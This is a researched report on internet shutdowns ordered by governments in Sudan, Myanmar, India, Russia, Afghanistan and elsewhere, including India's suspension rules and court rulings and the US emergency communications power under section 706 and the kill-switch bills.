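On 25 October 2021, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved Sudan's joint military and civilian government, declared a state of emergency and cut the internet. The next day he accused online media of "instigating sedition" but promised that service would gradually return, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan court orders end to internet shutdown*. Al-Hassan brought a complaint on behalf of a consumer protection society, so this time the case covered every subscriber. On 9 November a Khartoum judge ordered Zain, MTN and Sudani to restore service immediately.

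The companies did not comply with the first order. The head of the regulator announced that the shutdown would continue because the commander-in-chief had ordered it and his decision was "above all other decisions". The judge issued a second order on 11 November, but the companies argued that they did not have to act yet because it did not contain the word "immediately". Dabanga's *Sudan's internet blackout persists despite Khartoum court orders* reports that on 14 November the judge rejected Zain's reasons and confirmed that the original order stood. He then issued arrest warrants for the companies' chief executives. Global Voices' *In Sudan, the court stands on the side of unrestricted access* (2021) reports that they were to stay in custody until their customers were back online. Zain and MTN began restoring service on 18 November, nine days after the first order and 25 days into the blackout.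 Some social media sites remained restricted.

Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sudan* credits the court with ending the shutdown. The timing supports that, since the companies ignored three rulings but restored service within days once their executives faced arrest. However, Burhan had said from the start that service would return, and he may have been ready to allow it. If the judge did succeed, it seems clear that he did so by threatening the people who ran the companies, as the generals had. He could do this because the generals had left the civil courts open, and without a judge willing to sign the warrants, the executives would have had only the army to fear.

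### What the shutdowns achieved

The shutdowns most clearly helped the generals by making violence harder to see. In Sudan, connectivity collapsed on the day of the Khartoum killings. In Myanmar, the shutdown of 15 February came soon after people live-streamed the movements of troops and military vehicles, according to AFP's *Myanmar junta cuts internet as troops fire to break up protest* (2021). The UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar said that the nightly blackouts gave security forces impunity for arrests and violent crackdowns. The junta cut off mobile data just as killings of protesters rose sharply. Without the internet, people also went back to ordinary calls and text messages, which the army could intercept much more easily than messages on encrypted apps. Statistical studies have tried to measure how many abuses such blackouts hide or encourage.

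The generals were less successful at stopping people from organising. On 30 June 2019, four weeks into Sudan's first shutdown, opponents of the military held a mass march. The Internet Society quoted one Sudanese user who marvelled that they had arranged it without internet access. In Myanmar, daily protests grew during the first weeks of blocks and blackouts. But ARTICLE 19 found that the later loss of mobile data and public Wi-Fi severely limited activists' ability to organise and report abuses, so the longer and broader cuts may have worked better.

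The internet cuts also hurt the economy, which the junta now had to run. Companies could not pay salaries, transfers stalled, and hundreds of people queued at cash machines each day. In late April the junta began allowing selected services again, starting with local banks' apps.

None of this gave the junta lasting control of the country. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 76 of Myanmar's 95 shutdowns in 2025 to the junta and the other 19 to eight other perpetrators. Thailand cut phone lines, internet and electricity across the border in a campaign against cybercrime centres. The centres kept running on satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to residents at a large markup. China cut service in border villages during fighting. Resistance forces closed cafés that offered Starlink satellite internet and seized equipment, reportedly to stop leaks of information connected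 with the junta's airstrikes. They could cut access by controlling a town or the equipment in it, without taking over a state as the junta had.

A humanitarian worker said that residents of Tamu township in Myanmar, near the Indian border, watch their phones and go to underground shelters when the signal drops, because they expect an airstrike to follow. Shutdowns also hampered rescue work after the March 2025 earthquake, which killed more than 2,000 people.

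Sudan has been at war since April 2023, when fighting broke out between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Rosson and Anthonio count three shutdowns there in 2025. In July the authorities switched off mobile internet nationwide for part of the school exam period, although many people depended on it for their safety. That suggests the authorities could still cut mobile service centrally after more than two years of fighting, at least wherever the networks still worked.

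## India's regional shutdowns under written rules and court review

In Myanmar and Sudan, the law did little to restrain generals who had seized power by force. India is a fairer test of whether legal rules can restrain shutdowns because it has an elected government, written rules on who may cut off service and why, and courts that can overturn an order.

### From colonial public-order law to the 2024 rules

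Before 2017, Indian officials cut off the internet under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a public-order power that dates from British rule. It let a magistrate (here a local administrator, not a judge) order people to do or stop doing something in an urgent danger, such as a riot. In 2015 the Gujarat High Court upheld a magistrate's order blocking mobile internet, and the next year the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal at the outset. *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court's ruling on the Kashmir shutdown, recounts this history.

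Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act of 1885 gave officials a second legal basis for shutdowns. It let the central government or a state government stop "any message or class of messages" during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. Officials also had to consider the step "necessary or expedient" for one of five purposes, including public order and the security of the state. The Act did not define a public emergency, and the Supreme Court has said only that it must be serious and that officials must judge each case separately.

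In August 2017 the central government issued rules under the Telegraph Act for suspending telecom services. Normally only home secretaries, the senior civil servants who run the central and state home departments, could order a suspension. In "unavoidable" circumstances a lower-ranking authorised officer could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. On 10 November 2020, after the Supreme Court had criticised the lack of a time limit, the government capped each order at 15 days, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (2021).

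| Legal basis | Who may order | Longest single order | Review by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 144 | A magistrate | Two months, which the state government can extend by up to six | The magistrate or the state government can withdraw the order |
| 2017 rules | Home secretary, or an authorised officer if the home secretary confirms within 24 hours | No limit | Committee meets within five working days |
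| 2017 rules after the 2020 judgment and amendment | The same | 15 days | The same, then again every seven working days |
| 2024 rules | The same | 15 days | Committee meets within five days and may set the order aside |

The review committees consist entirely of senior officials. The Cabinet Secretary chairs the central committee, and the other members are the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications. A state committee has the state's chief secretary, its law secretary and one other secretary, who cannot be the home secretary. Anyone affected can also challenge a shutdown order in a High Court.

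The Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaced the Telegraph Act, and its suspension power took effect on 26 June 2024, according to Greater Kashmir (2024). The grounds for a suspension are still a public emergency or the interest of public safety. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024), which took effect that November, now require officials to publish each order, give reasons, and specify the area, type of service and duration. Before issuing an order, they must also consider whether any other reasonable means would achieve the same purpose. But the rules don't limit how many times officials can renew an order.

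### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

On 4 August 2019 the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir cut mobile, landline and internet service in the Kashmir valley. The next day the central government ended the region's special constitutional status, and magistrates used section 144 to restrict movement and gatherings. The internet ban extended to hospitals and schools, according to Global Voices Advox's *Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir unconstitutional* (2020). Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the Kashmir Times, said she could not publish its Srinagar edition for more than two months. She and Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the restrictions.

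The petitioners had to challenge orders they had not seen. The government first claimed the orders were privileged. It then dropped that claim but produced only samples, saying officials withdrew and changed the orders from day to day and producing them all would be difficult. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold them.

In its judgment of 10 January 2020, the court held that the constitution protects speech and business carried on over the internet. Shutdowns must therefore be proportionate, which means officials must consider less intrusive measures and keep the restriction no wider or longer than the emergency requires. They may not suspend service indefinitely, and they must publish every order so that those affected can challenge it, even though the 2017 rules did not mention publication. The court also told the review committees to re-examine each suspension every seven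 working days.

However, the court did not restore anyone's service, although the shutdown had by then lasted more than five months. It told the authorities to review their orders, revoke any that broke these principles, and consider reopening access to hospital services, online banking and government websites. It took no position on whether people have a right to internet access itself, because no lawyer had argued the point. It also rejected the argument that a restriction on a right can never be a complete ban. Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) accurately summarises the ruling as allowing a government to shut down the internet completely if the measure is temporary, necessary and proportionate. The headline on the Global Voices Advox article overstates the ruling by saying that the court declared the ban unconstitutional.

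The court explained it had not seen all the orders and could not tell which were still in force. The government therefore benefited from its own failure to produce them. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, still thought the judgment gave people a sound legal basis for challenging later shutdowns.

The authorities then eased the restrictions gradually. On 14 January they allowed fixed-line connections for hospitals and similar institutions in Kashmir. In five districts of neighbouring Jammu, mobile customers with monthly contracts could use 2G, an old and very slow form of mobile data, to reach a list of approved websites. The list had 329 sites by 31 January and 1,674 by 24 February. Social media and virtual private networks stayed blocked. From 4 March people could visit any website, but mobile data was still restricted to 2G.

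Later that month India went into lockdown because of COVID-19. A journalists' foundation, an association of private schools and a third petitioner asked the Supreme Court to restore 4G. They argued that doctors needed faster connections to get medical information and that pupils could not follow video lessons. The government replied that people could download official health information over 2G, that fixed lines had no speed limit, and that schools were teaching by television and radio.

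The Supreme Court of India responded in *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), an order dated 11 May. The judges noted that the restrictions covered the whole territory and that the authorities had given no reasons why every district needed them. Under the January judgment, the lack of reasons looks like a serious defect. But the judges said they could not ignore cross-border terrorism, and they left the 2G limit in place.

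The judges referred the question to a special committee of three officials: the central government's home and communications secretaries and the chief secretary of Jammu and Kashmir. They explained that the ordinary review committee had only state-level members, while the case affected the whole nation. That reasoning supports adding central officials but hardly justifies excluding everyone else. All three members belonged to the governments that were defending the restrictions in court. Service at 4G speeds returned across the territory in February 2021, nine months after the order and 18 months after the first cut.

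### The government's defence and its evidence

The government's concern about rumours has some basis. In 2018, mobs in several Indian states killed people after false stories about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. In the Kashmir case, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta argued that social media can carry incitement to many people at once, that people use false news and fake images to spread violence, and that some of the messages came from abroad. He said officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens. Attorney General K. K. Venugopal added that the authorities had taken similar steps in 2016 after the killing of a militant, and that not acting could have led to huge violence.

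As evidence, the government showed the court photographs, tweets and messages by Kashmiri political leaders that it considered inflammatory. By May 2020 it also had a count of 108 terrorist incidents in Jammu and Kashmir between 5 August 2019 and 25 April 2020, in which 30 civilians and more than 20 members of the security forces died. After the hearing it submitted a further list of 11 incidents in ten days. The petitioners did not dispute the 108 incidents but argued that terrorism had declined since the internet first reached the region.

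The figures show that the threat was real. They are much weaker evidence that slow internet reduced it, because all these incidents happened while restrictions were in force, and the figures included no comparison that could show whether there would have been more attacks with 4G. They also give little support for applying the same 2G limit to both provinces, since 99 of the 108 incidents took place in Kashmir province and only nine in Jammu province. Researchers have since tried to measure whether Indian shutdowns reduce violence.

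Mehta also told the court in 2019 that it was impossible to block some websites and leave the rest open, and that an attempt to do so in 2017 had failed. The court replied that the state should at least have looked into selective blocking. Four days after the judgment, the authorities introduced their list of approved sites. The list shows that a total cut was not the only option, though Mehta may have been right that blocking only some sites was impossible, since it is easier to open a few hundred sites than to close off a few whose operators are determined to stay reachable. His statement that officials had never restricted the internet in Jammu is also hard to reconcile with the January order, which gave mobile users there only slow access to approved sites.

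Manipur, in north-east India, shows why a government might want a shutdown and what a shutdown can hide. In May 2023 violence broke out there between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo communities. The state government cut internet access, citing the risk that rumours and images would inflame the violence, and kept mobile data off for most of the rest of the year through a series of short orders. In early May a mob paraded two women naked and filmed it. The video became public only in July, and arrests quickly followed.

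### Which rules bound officials

Officials have been much better at producing the documents the rules require than at limiting shutdowns. The rule on confirming urgent orders is a good example. When the Supreme Court examined the Kashmir shutdown in 2019, it had before it four orders from regional police chiefs and four from the home department confirming them. Jammu and Kashmir later told the parliamentary committee that it had issued 93 orders since the January 2020 judgment, of which 76 confirmed directions from authorised officers. The route meant for unavoidable circumstances seems to have become the normal one. The home department signed as required, but there is no sign that its review changed much.

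The 15-day limit has had a similarly modest effect. Between 14 January and 27 April 2020, before the limit existed, the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir issued 13 orders, never more than 13 days apart, so a 15-day cap would not have required them to issue any more. In Manipur the cap was in force throughout, and the state government complied by renewing its orders. Officials have to decide again when a short order expires, and in early 2020 their new decisions sometimes relaxed the restrictions slightly, but the limit doesn't require them to end a shutdown. In *Anuradha Bhasin* the Supreme Court of India said that repeated orders under section 144 would be an abuse of power, but it did not say the same about repeated suspension orders.

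The review committees were supposed to check renewals, but nobody can show that they work. In 2021, the parliamentary committee noted that the Department of Telecommunications had no record of how many orders the review committees had overturned. It recommended adding retired judges, prominent citizens and other outsiders to them, and asked the department to explore including local members of parliament. The department refused, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023). It argued that a state's law secretary usually comes from the judicial service and so brings a neutral perspective, and that citizens can always go to court. But the law secretary is only one of three members, and the other two have no such background.

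The 2024 rules left the membership of the review committees much as it was. One improvement is that a committee may now expressly set an order aside, whereas the 2017 rules required it only to record its findings. The 2024 rules omit the Supreme Court's requirement of a fresh review every seven working days, although each renewal goes to the committee as a new order. They also do not require the committees to publish their findings. PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* pointed out this omission while the rules were still in draft, and reported that the Supreme Court had said in 2024 that the findings must be published.

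The duty to publish suspension orders has probably done more good. In 2019 the petitioners could not obtain the orders, but by May 2020 the Supreme Court could list 13 of them. But no central authority checks whether the states comply. In 2021 the parliamentary committee found that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of state-ordered shutdowns. The government had no way to confirm or correct a media report's count of 518 shutdowns between January 2012 and March 2021.

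The committee called for a public national database recording the reasons for each shutdown, its duration and the result of its review. The government replied that this was unnecessary because officials already had to publish their orders. In 2023 the committee said it deplored this response and repeated its recommendation. The government's answer is less convincing because the rules don't say where orders must be published. PRS notes this gap in the draft 2024 rules, and it remains in the final version. Without the records the committee asked for, the central government can't tell whether states are following the law, and would struggle to show that shutdowns prevent violence.

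The legal conditions for ordering a shutdown have been the weakest restraint. The 2021 report criticised the law for still leaving "public emergency" and "public safety" undefined, according to Madhyamam's *Frequent suspension of Internet on flimsy grounds not justifiable*. It also found that officials had "grossly misused" the suspension rules, ThePrint reported. States have used the rules to prevent cheating in exams, which PRS suggests falls short of a public emergency. Officials can still use the older public-order power as well. In Kashmir in 2025, they used section 163, the successor to section 144, to ban unauthorised virtual private networks. Police arrested about 800 people after searching phones for banned apps, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

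How often a state shuts down the internet seems to depend more on its government and security situation than on the national rules. Kerala told the parliamentary committee that it had not suspended service since the rules came in. Bihar, which reported six shutdowns in the two years to August 2020, has its own guidelines that treat a shutdown as a last resort and exempt some government services, such as banking and railways. Jammu and Kashmir had 93 orders under the same national rules. The comparison shows that the rules allow almost any level of use, but it is weak evidence of which government was more restrained, because Jammu and Kashmir faced an insurgency that Kerala did not.

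India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017, according to The Wire. They affected 12 states and territories. The new rules were in force all year and may have helped, but one year's figure cannot show whether the drop came from the rules or from a calmer year. The government still publishes no national record that researchers could use to try to separate the two.

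## How the accepted reasons for shutdowns widened

Indian states have shut down the internet to stop cheating in exams, using a power meant for public emergencies. Such mission creep, the spread of a power beyond its original purposes, has happened in many countries. Egypt's government cut communications in 2011 to contain unrest. Iraq was already cutting the internet for school exams by 2016, when the KeepItOn coalition began keeping records, so the records can't show whether elections or exams were the next reason for shutdowns. They do show later reasons, including drone defence in Russia and public morality in Afghanistan, both in 2025.

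### Triggers and stated reasons

KeepItOn classifies shutdowns by trigger, meaning the event or situation in which they happened. The 2022 and 2023 counts below come from Access Now (2024), the 2024 counts from Access Now's summary, and the 2025 counts from Rosson and Anthonio.

| Trigger | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 36 | 74 | 103 | 125 |
| Protests and political instability | 63 | 63 | 74 | 64 |
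| Elections | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Exams | 8 | 12 | 16 | 11 |

Conflict overtook protests as the leading trigger for shutdowns in 2023 and has stayed ahead since. Only part of the growth in conflict shutdowns comes from governments using their shutdown powers for new purposes, because armies cause many wartime shutdowns by force, without using any legal power. Protest shutdowns now occur in fewer countries. KeepItOn counted 65 of them in 30 countries in 2019 and 64 in 19 countries in 2025.

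The widening is clearer in shutdowns outside the table's four categories. Those categories add up to 212 shutdowns in 2025, so at least 101 of that year's 313 had another trigger or an unknown one. Pakistan cut service during religious holidays five times. Iraq cut off one operator, Korek Telecom, over what officials called unpaid debts and regulatory violations, though the company said the motive was political. Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another.

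In *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark*, Taye sorts the reasons governments gave for the 116 shutdowns they acknowledged in 2019. The most common was fighting fake news, hate speech or incitement (33), followed by "precautionary measures" (30), public safety (24) and national security (14). Governments cited exams for only three. Observers, however, most often attributed the shutdowns to protests, military operations or communal violence. Taye concludes that when a government cites "public safety", it may expect protests and want to disrupt them.

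That inference is often plausible, but it comes from campaigners, who have better evidence for it in some cases than in others. When Bangladesh cut mobile service along its border with India on 31 December 2019, it cited national security. Observers speculated that it wanted to discourage people from fleeing the unrest in India, but Taye offers no direct evidence for that. The official reason and the suspected one can also both be true, since a government may fear real violence at a protest that it would like to stop anyway.

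### Elections

Benin had held multiparty elections since the 1990s, and many activists did not expect a shutdown during the April 2019 parliamentary election. On election day the government slowed social media and then blocked it. When people switched to virtual private networks, it blocked those too and took the whole country offline. Afterwards it invited citizens to check information through official channels and warned them against sharing fake news. A second shutdown followed a few days later without clear justification.

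Election shutdowns don't always end with the election. Uganda blocked Facebook around its 2021 vote and kept it blocked throughout 2023. Tanzanian authorities partly restricted access during the 2020 election. KeepItOn counted one shutdown in Tanzania that year and eight in 2025, including the five-day national blackout.

In Belarus, the authorities began blocking and throttling platforms the day before the January 2025 presidential vote. They stopped only after the election commission declared Aleksandr Lukashenko the winner with over 86% of the vote. Lukashenko had threatened beforehand to cut the internet if mass protests broke out, which left little doubt about the motive.

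### School and recruitment exams

Exam shutdowns are unusual because officials openly give the same reason that observers infer. In Iraq, the education ministry asks for the cut and the communications ministry is responsible for carrying it out. During the 2025 exam periods, people lost the internet for about two hours a day. Between May and September, there were 36 nationwide exam cuts and 16 more that affected only the Kurdistan region.

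The scope differs in other countries. Syria's Assad government began cutting access nationwide, and the practice has continued since its fall. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps, while Kenya has blocked only Telegram, every year since 2023. The Quint lists Rajasthan among five Indian states that shut down the internet in 2023 for protests, religious holidays and exams, but doesn't separate the shutdowns by reason.

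Exam shutdowns have become more common, whether counted by individual cut or by exam period. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre recorded 17 cuts in 2019 and 85 in 2024, while KeepItOn counted eight exam periods with shutdowns in 2020 and 16 in 2024. Exams account for 81.1% of all the shutdowns the Internet Society has recorded in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

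These shutdowns probably do little to stop cheating. Candidates can still take ordinary phone calls through hidden earpieces, and Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi can work without an internet connection. Access Now goes further and says the cuts have proven futile "over and over". Neither organisation compares cheating with and without a shutdown, so that claim is stronger than the evidence they offer. Even so, whoever wants to take a country offline should have to show that doing so reduces cheating.

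There are cheaper ways to prevent cheating. Schools can collect phones at the door, search for earpieces and seat candidates apart, which would also catch the cheating that a shutdown misses. An Iranian official said in 2021 that one purpose of recent disruptions was to stop the sale of exam questions. If leaked papers are the problem, an education ministry can guard them better, distribute them later or print several versions. These measures affect only the people involved in the exam. They require ministry staff and money, whereas a shutdown mostly burdens people outside the ministry, which may be why ministries keep asking for shutdowns.

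A two-hour cut can also coincide with an emergency. In February 2023, an earthquake struck the region while Iraq was blocking social media for at least eight hours a day because of exams.

### Drones in Russia, morality in Afghanistan

Russia's case for shutdowns has more substance. A drone carrying a SIM card can use the mobile network to communicate or improve its navigation, and the authorities say cutting mobile internet during an attack prevents this. Regional cuts multiplied from May 2025. By 21 September 2026, 59 regions had reported restrictions, according to *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026).

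Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian internet lawyer, told Antoniuk that the cuts reduce attacks "to some extent" but can't stop them all, because drones can also navigate by satellite or use radio links. He pointed out that attacks had increased despite two years of shutdowns. That doesn't prove the cuts useless, since more Ukrainian attacks might have succeeded without them. A better test is whether officials limit the cuts to places under threat. Rosson and Anthonio cite a finding by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that 26 of the regions that lost mobile internet in May and June 2025 had no drone attacks. Access Now (2026) also sees limited evidence that the shutdowns were necessary.

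The cuts also interfere with warnings. Before a drone strike on a factory in Izhevsk in 2025, no siren sounded, and mobile internet disruptions kept residents from seeing alerts on Telegram. Three people died and 35 were injured. The Russian digital rights project Na Svyazi argued that the victims could have escaped with a timely warning. The authorities exempt a "whitelist" of sites and apps from the cuts, including the emergency ministry's app. But Darbinyan said that even this app's notifications may fail, because they depend on Google systems that are not on the list.

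Officials soon used the same tools for other occasions. In 2025 they cut service around Moscow's Victory Day celebrations and visits by President Vladimir Putin. In October 2026 the government announced three days of possible mobile disruption in central Moscow during two international summits, with whitelisted services still available, as Antoniuk reported in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*. The original reason could still apply, since a summit might attract a drone attack, but the announcement tied the restrictions to the summit dates and did not require anyone to detect a drone.

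In 2025 the Taliban imposed four shutdowns in Afghanistan, some regional and some national, affecting more than 43 million people. The Taliban said the shutdowns were necessary to "curb immorality". Rosson and Anthonio see them as part of a wider effort to increase censorship, which had included an attempt to ban smartphones. For women and girls, whom the Taliban had already barred from education and work, the internet was the last way to get information from outside. The shutdowns coincided with a deadly earthquake and hampered rescue efforts.

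Papua New Guinea's police minister gave a partly similar reason, "misinformation and pornography", for shutting down Facebook for two days that March. Critics suspected the government wanted to control public debate, and the prime minister was due in court in a corruption case at the time.

Morality is a much looser justification than exams or drone attacks, because officials can claim at any time that immorality persists, whereas exams follow a timetable and drone attacks eventually end.

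### Why the reasons spread

The first shutdown is usually the hardest to arrange. Officials need a legal basis, equipment, and a list of people to call at each operator, and all of these remain available afterwards. Egypt's committee of ministries and phone companies, set up for a strike in 2008, was already in place for the revolution in 2011. Russia's whitelist made a shutdown in the capital easier to tolerate because banks and shops could stay online. In KeepItOn's records for 2016 to 2024, only 23 offenders confined their shutdowns to a single calendar year. That fits the idea that shutdowns are easy to repeat, although some of the 23 started only recently, and countries with repeated shutdowns may simply have had repeated crises.

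Kenya is a less certain example. Access Now reports that Kenya first appeared in KeepItOn's records in 2023, when it blocked Telegram during exams. In 2024 it probably shut down the internet during protests. The exam block may have made the later shutdown easier to order without making it easier to carry out, because blocking one app and disrupting a national connection take different technical steps.

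Vague legal terms let officials add new purposes without changing the law. For example, the undefined terms in India's rules allowed shutdowns for exams. Papua New Guinea's police minister switched off Facebook over pornography, among other reasons, under a national security law that the government had justified as a way to fight terrorism and cybercrime. He could do so without the legislature debating whether pornography was a good reason.

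The power also tends to pass to lower-level officials who consider only their own problem. Rosson and Anthonio describe Russia's regional cuts as the work of an "uncoordinated web of authorities". In 2019, police had the Wi-Fi in London Underground stations switched off to deter disruption by climate protesters. An education ministry will care more about exam results than about hospitals or shops, and a regional security official may fear blame for a drone strike more than complaints about slow phones.

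Few officials face consequences for a shutdown. The Egyptian ministers who ordered the 2011 blackout ultimately escaped liability. In most of the 2023 cases, governments offered no explanation, and in 93% of that year's cases they gave the public no advance notice, which left people little chance to object before service stopped.

Governments may also copy their neighbours. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre calculated the chance that a country with no earlier shutdown in their data would have its first in a given year between 2020 and 2025. The chance was 9.5% if a country sharing a land border had had a shutdown the year before, and about 1.0% if none had. The two groups caution that this gap does not establish causation. Neighbours often share wars, unrest and election seasons. The data also start in 2019, so a country with an older history of shutdowns could be wrongly counted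 as having its first. The spread of exam shutdowns around the Middle East is probably better evidence of copying, because exams happen everywhere and no regional crisis explains why several neighbours chose the same unusual remedy.

### Where governments stopped or held back

This trend can reverse for a while, as it did with election shutdowns. KeepItOn counted 12 in each of 2018 and 2019, but only five in each of 2022 and 2023. Before Senegal's 2019 presidential election, activists pressed the government until the communications authority publicly promised to keep the internet on. Nigeria's regulator made a similar promise that year, and both countries kept their promises. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Sierra Leone made and kept such promises in 2023.

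Access Now credits years of advocacy for this. Of the 18 high-risk countries where it campaigned in 2023, only Gabon had an election shutdown. The public promises make the claim credible, since a shutdown would embarrass a regulator that had just promised open access. However, Access Now is judging its own campaign, and nobody knows how many of the 18 would have cut access without it. The count returned to 12 in 2024, a year with a record number of elections, and stayed there in 2025.

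The promises also covered only elections. Senegal shut down the internet during protests in 2023. The Congolese authorities did so in the city of Goma in January 2025, as rebels advanced, and blocked platforms across the country a week later. Sierra Leone has a better record so far. Access Now's *The worst year in shutdowns* does not list it among the African countries with shutdowns in 2024, and KeepItOn does not list it for 2025. Benin is also absent from both lists, despite the alarm in 2019, though it is unclear what changed there.

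Opposition inside a government has achieved less. In 2023, for the first time, Iraq's communications ministry publicly challenged the education ministry's request to cut the internet during exams, but the cuts went ahead.

Courts and protesters have ended individual shutdowns. In December 2019, a court in Guwahati made the Indian state of Assam restore the internet nine days after the state had cut it during protests, according to Global Voices' *Internet shutdowns in 2019* (2020). In September 2025, Nepal lifted its ban on 26 platforms after four days of the ban and mass protests against it. More than 75 people were reportedly killed. The prime minister resigned days later, a rare case of a leader losing office after a shutdown, although the protesters were also angry about corruption and the police violence.

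In 2025, after sustained demands for accountability, Bangladesh's authorities proposed going further than any of these, with a law under which nobody could shut down telecommunications or internet access "under any circumstance". The law would prevent officials from citing some other reason for a shutdown, as they still can when a promise covers only elections.

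## United States emergency power over communications and the internet kill-switch bills

In 2011, soon after Egypt's internet blackout, three US senators proposed denying every federal official, including the president, the authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither this proposal nor the bills of 2009 to 2011 that critics called "kill switch" bills because of the emergency powers they would have given the president. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 still lets the president close communications facilities in wartime, and it may well cover the internet.

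### What section 706 allows

Federal emergency power over communications began with radio. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to put all the country's radio stations under the Navy, according to Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* Congress kept a version of that power in the Communications Act of 1934. In January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it added a separate power over wire communications. The U.S. Code sets different conditions for each power.

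| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
| When the president may act | After proclaiming war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; also to preserve US neutrality | After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States |
| What the president may do | Suspend the rules for stations, close them, remove their equipment, or let a government department use or control them | The same, for any "facility or station for wire communication" |
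| When the power ends | No fixed date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

To use either power, the president must also consider it necessary for national security or defence. But the law does not define a threat of war or a national emergency, and it does not require the president to show that a smaller step would fail. The government must compensate owners when it uses or controls their facilities, but the section does not provide compensation when the government only closes a facility. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

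At least one president seems to have invoked these powers, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by the former telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce, states that none has. The notes to the U.S. Code list an executive order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations and priority for certain messages. President Harry Truman revoked it in 1947. But the order is a poor precedent for closing a modern data network because it dealt with radio and message priority.

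### Whether it covers the internet

Much of the internet runs over cables, so the wire power is the obvious candidate as the legal basis for a shutdown. In its report on one of the kill-switch bills, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (2010), the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee interpreted section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications and shut down a network. Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, had told the committee that the government might be able to direct companies' response to a cyber emergency under section 706 and other laws, which he did not specify. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that the administration would name no authority except the 1934 Act, and filed a freedom of information request in August 2011.

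*Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that a court would probably uphold such an order. It relies on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case, which held that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. If section 706 covers the internet, the only real obstacle is that the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war. The Pentagon made such a proclamation easier to imagine in 2011 by declaring that a cyberattack could be an act of war.

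Opderbeck is less sure that the section applies to the internet at all. He thinks this depends partly on how much authority the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio companies, has over internet providers. Many people who feared a kill switch also wanted the FCC to stop providers from favouring some traffic. Opderbeck points out that winning that argument might also enlarge the president's emergency power. The text only partly supports this worry, because the power to suspend rules depends on what the FCC has prescribed, but the clause on closing facilities does not mention the FCC.

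Laura West thinks the United States may need to isolate or shut down parts of its networks during a massive cyberattack, but she calls the existing legal authorities for doing so "wholly inadequate".

News reports often failed to distinguish the two triggers. McCullagh (2011), for example, quoted "public peril or disaster" when explaining how the law might cover the internet, but those words apply only to radio. For cables, the president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war. The distinction protects mobile users much less, because phones connect by radio. Joyce believes a president could order all licensed mobile networks to shut down, and the looser radio trigger would seem to allow that in an emergency unrelated to war.

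### The Cybersecurity Act of 2009

Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the first kill-switch bill, S. 773, in April 2009. The original version would have let the president declare an emergency and then "order the limitation or shutdown of Internet traffic" (quoted in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal) to and from compromised networks. This power covered federal networks and those of "critical infrastructure", which in the bill's examples included banks, farms, hospitals and shipping companies. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reports that the senators' proposal would also have let the government order certain networks or websites disconnected.

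After protests, the senators redrafted the bill that summer. The new version dropped the explicit shutdown power but would have let the president declare an emergency, direct the national response, and decide which private networks were critical. *Presidential Internet Kill Switch May Still Be Alive* (Mark, 2009) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, found it unclear whether directing the response could still include cutting off traffic.

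A later version, in March 2010, required the government to work out emergency plans with industry and stated that the bill did not expand the president's existing authority. That removed the new power, so what a president could do in an emergency still depended on section 706.

### How the Lieberman-Collins bill would have worked

Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, S. 3480, on 10 June 2010. The report from Lieberman's committee said the bill filled a gap in existing law, because Section 706 might let the president shut down a whole network but not order something smaller, such as blocking one identifiable type of malicious traffic. Section 706 also might not let the president give instructions to a power company, the report said. In a simulated cyberattack that February, former deputy attorney general Jamie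 Gorelick, playing the attorney general, had repeatedly objected that the law did not settle what the president could direct private companies to do.

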